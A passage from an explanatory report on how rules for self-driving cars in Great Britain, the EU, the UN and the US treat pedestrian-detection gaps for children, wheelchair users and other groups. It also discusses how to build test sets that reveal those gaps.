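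Developers can't get consent from everyone a passing car films. Blurring faces helps, but neighbours may still recognise the only wheelchair user on a street, and blurring changes the images the detector uses. A developer can avoid much of the problem by recruiting volunteers for the test set and asking them how they describe themselves. A large company could realistically recruit 300 wheelchair users. If the system detects all of them, that is enough to support a 1% upper limit on its failure rate. But volunteers may not be typical, and people with the most severe disabilities are probably the least likely to take part.

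Broad categories can hide the gap that a test is meant to find. If 5% of the disabled people in a test use wheelchairs, and the detector misses 40% of them but 10% of everyone else, its miss rate for disabled people as a whole is 11.5%, which looks almost normal. The category also groups people who face different risks. A wheelchair user looks different to a camera. A deaf pedestrian does not, but is at risk if the car relies on its horn.

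Racial categories have a similar weakness, because a detector responds to reflected light, clothing and shape rather than ancestry. Developers therefore need labels for visible features, such as height, mobility aids and skin tone, to find the cause of a failure. Regulators need the categories in equality law as well to check a car for discrimination. Testing with volunteers can provide both kinds of label, whereas annotators of street images have to guess them.

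### What the law asks for

Many countries, including the UK and EU members, use type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The table compares the main rules for self-driving cars as of December 2026.

| Rules | Evidence required | Who checks it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
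| Great Britain (draft principles) | Safe behaviour overall and in different road and weather conditions, with no "disproportionate" rise in risk for any group | The transport secretary, before authorisation and then yearly for the whole fleet | A yearly report on the fleet |
| EU type approval | Overall risk, and safe operation within the declared conditions | An approval authority or its technical service | Data from use go to the authorities |
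| UN regulation (expected to apply from early 2027) | A safety case measured against an overall standard | An approval authority, in countries with type approval | Incident reports go to the authorities |
| US federal law | Compliance with general vehicle standards, then crash reports | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards | Crash reports, with some details removed |

None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for children, wheelchair users or any other group.

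### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers must take into account when deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The Act aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. Both aims concern overall safety, and the example's fleet at normal speed would probably meet them.

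Ministers promised further protection for vulnerable road users while the Act was going through Parliament. According to PACTS (2024), a parliamentary advisory council on transport safety, notes published with the bill said that the statement would include a principle on equality and fairness, meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles did not adversely affect these users.

The draft statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) has no principle with that name, but under principle 6 vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under principle 7, they should interact safely with people at particular risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. The department also says in the document that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. That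 is stricter than principle 6, which seems to allow an increase in risk as long as it isn't disproportionate.

The draft doesn't define "disproportionate" or specify which groups a developer has to test. Doubling the risk to wheelchair users while halving it for others would be hard to call proportionate, but officials could reasonably disagree about a 10% rise for wheelchair users.

Principle 10 is the only one that deals directly with data. When developers use data from human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This standard would exclude drivers who break the law by failing to stop at a crossing. It would not remove bias from situations where stopping is a courtesy, and it does not require the pedestrians in the data to be representative.

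The department decided against a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to tell statistically whether they have met one. As with crash records, this problem is much worse for small groups of people, so most of the evidence about them will have to come from tests before authorisation. The department wants to assess vehicles by their behaviour, which could include track tests with dummies in wheelchairs, but the draft does not require such tests.

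In an earlier call for evidence, 85% of the 59 respondents who answered the question supported a principle on equality and fairness, according to the Department for Transport's summary. Some respondents wanted crash reports to record the protected characteristics of the people involved, which are traits covered by equality law, such as age, disability and race. A couple saw no reason to treat self-driving cars differently from other vehicles in this respect. Opponents of the principle argued that fairness wasn't relevant to road safety, or that the UN rules already covered it. The department classed none of the 65 organisations that replied as a disability group.

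In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Living Streets, a charity that represents pedestrians, says operators should show that their cars can mix safely with all road users in each location before driving there. It warns that people who look or move in ways the training didn't cover may be at greater risk. It also notes that the Royal National Institute of Blind People sees self-driving cars as a chance for disabled people to travel more independently. Both views can be right, because the cars can help disabled people as passengers and still put them at greater risk as pedestrians. But the blind person who can finally travel alone may not be the wheelchair user whom the car fails to detect, so a benefit to disabled people as a group doesn't settle whether the risk is distributed fairly.

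The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

### The European Union

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU type-approval rules for driverless vehicles that drive in a set area or on a set route, and for automated parking. Manufacturers must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the "overall level of risk" compared with human driving in similar services and situations. The fleet at normal speed would pass under that definition.

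Other parts of the regulation offer some protection to particular groups. It includes wheelchair users in its list of what a vehicle might need to detect and respond to, and calls for manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account when the vehicle tries to avoid a collision. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics. This rule prevents a manufacturer from programming a car to spare a young person over an old one, but it doesn't address a system that detects one of them less often, because failing to detect someone doesn't involve weighing their life.

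The regulation is more specific about driving conditions than about people. The vehicle must recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels and the time of day where its operating domain depends on them, and stop safely at the limits of that domain. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, using crash records, data on careful human drivers and the state of the art where these are available. The approval authority or its technical service then assesses the result.

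The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, criticised a draft of the regulation because its tests mainly involved other vehicles. The council argued that this was not enough for cities, where the cars would meet many pedestrians and cyclists.

A later amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for automated parking, but not for robotaxis. For several of its tests, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" to be placed in the car's path, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that could detect a six-year-old but not a toddler might therefore be tested with a dummy the size of a six-year-old. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra tests, so it could insist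 on a toddler-sized dummy, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has much stronger rules on data. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people the system is meant to be used on. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health and safety, and take account of where the system will operate. The Act allows them to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only under strict conditions and when other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough.

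Those rules do not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle laws from most of the Act, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 10 also contains the permission to process sensitive data for bias correction, so under the 2024 text a carmaker cannot rely on that permission.

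Robots come under different product laws, and the Act as adopted in 2024 applies to some robots. A robot's learned component counts as high-risk if it serves a safety function and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A detector that stops a robot arm when someone comes near could qualify, while software that decides where a delivery robot waits might not, even if the robot blocks a kerb ramp. The duties for high-risk components were originally due to start in August 2027, and the Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them by up to a year, so they were not binding in December 2026 under either timetable.

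### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules: a regulation for countries with type approval, and a global technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

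The central standard, a comparison with a competent and careful human driver, again concerns overall safety. A manufacturer could include results for children and wheelchair users in its safety case, and an authority could ask for them. But the standard does not specify whether a low risk to everyone else can offset a high risk to a small group.

Guidance on the regulation could narrow that gap, but the proposals leave manufacturers much freedom. Under one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, with no approach presumed better than another. Another, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would add children and animals to the examples of safety-relevant objects, on the grounds that neither can be expected to follow traffic rules or react predictably to a vehicle's signals. Naming children would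 make it harder for a manufacturer to leave them out of a safety case, but it would not set how reliably a car must detect them.

Carmakers have welcomed the UN rules, and industry respondents in Britain opposed a stricter national standard because it would not match the UN's. The motoring federation FIA was more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

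### The United States

The UN vote does not change American law by itself. Under the agreement the United States has signed, each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, told NHTSA that a safety case would be of little use without independent review. American law relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually steps in only after a problem appears on the road. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report both how far their cars have driven and how often they have crashed. In its 2024 survey of American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that self-driving cars detect people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.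 Such a test could easily include children and wheelchair users, and would produce results much sooner than crash records.

Federal crash reporting has moved towards lighter requirements. When NHTSA sought to renew its reporting order in 2026, it proposed reducing the burden on companies and focusing on information critical to safety. In July it also asked for comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, accessible design and data reporting. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the comment period runs until July 2027, so the guidance will not be final soon. Guidance also does not bind manufacturers the way a safety standard does.

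States have more power over how the cars operate. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* assigns responsibility for vehicles to the federal government, and responsibility for human drivers and most other aspects of driving to the states. A driverless car blurs that division because its software is part of the vehicle and also acts as the driver. In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test or deploy driverless cars, and a separate permit to carry paying passengers. A state with a permit system could ask for safety results for children or wheelchair users before it issues a permit, although federal law limits its power to set performance standards for the vehicle.
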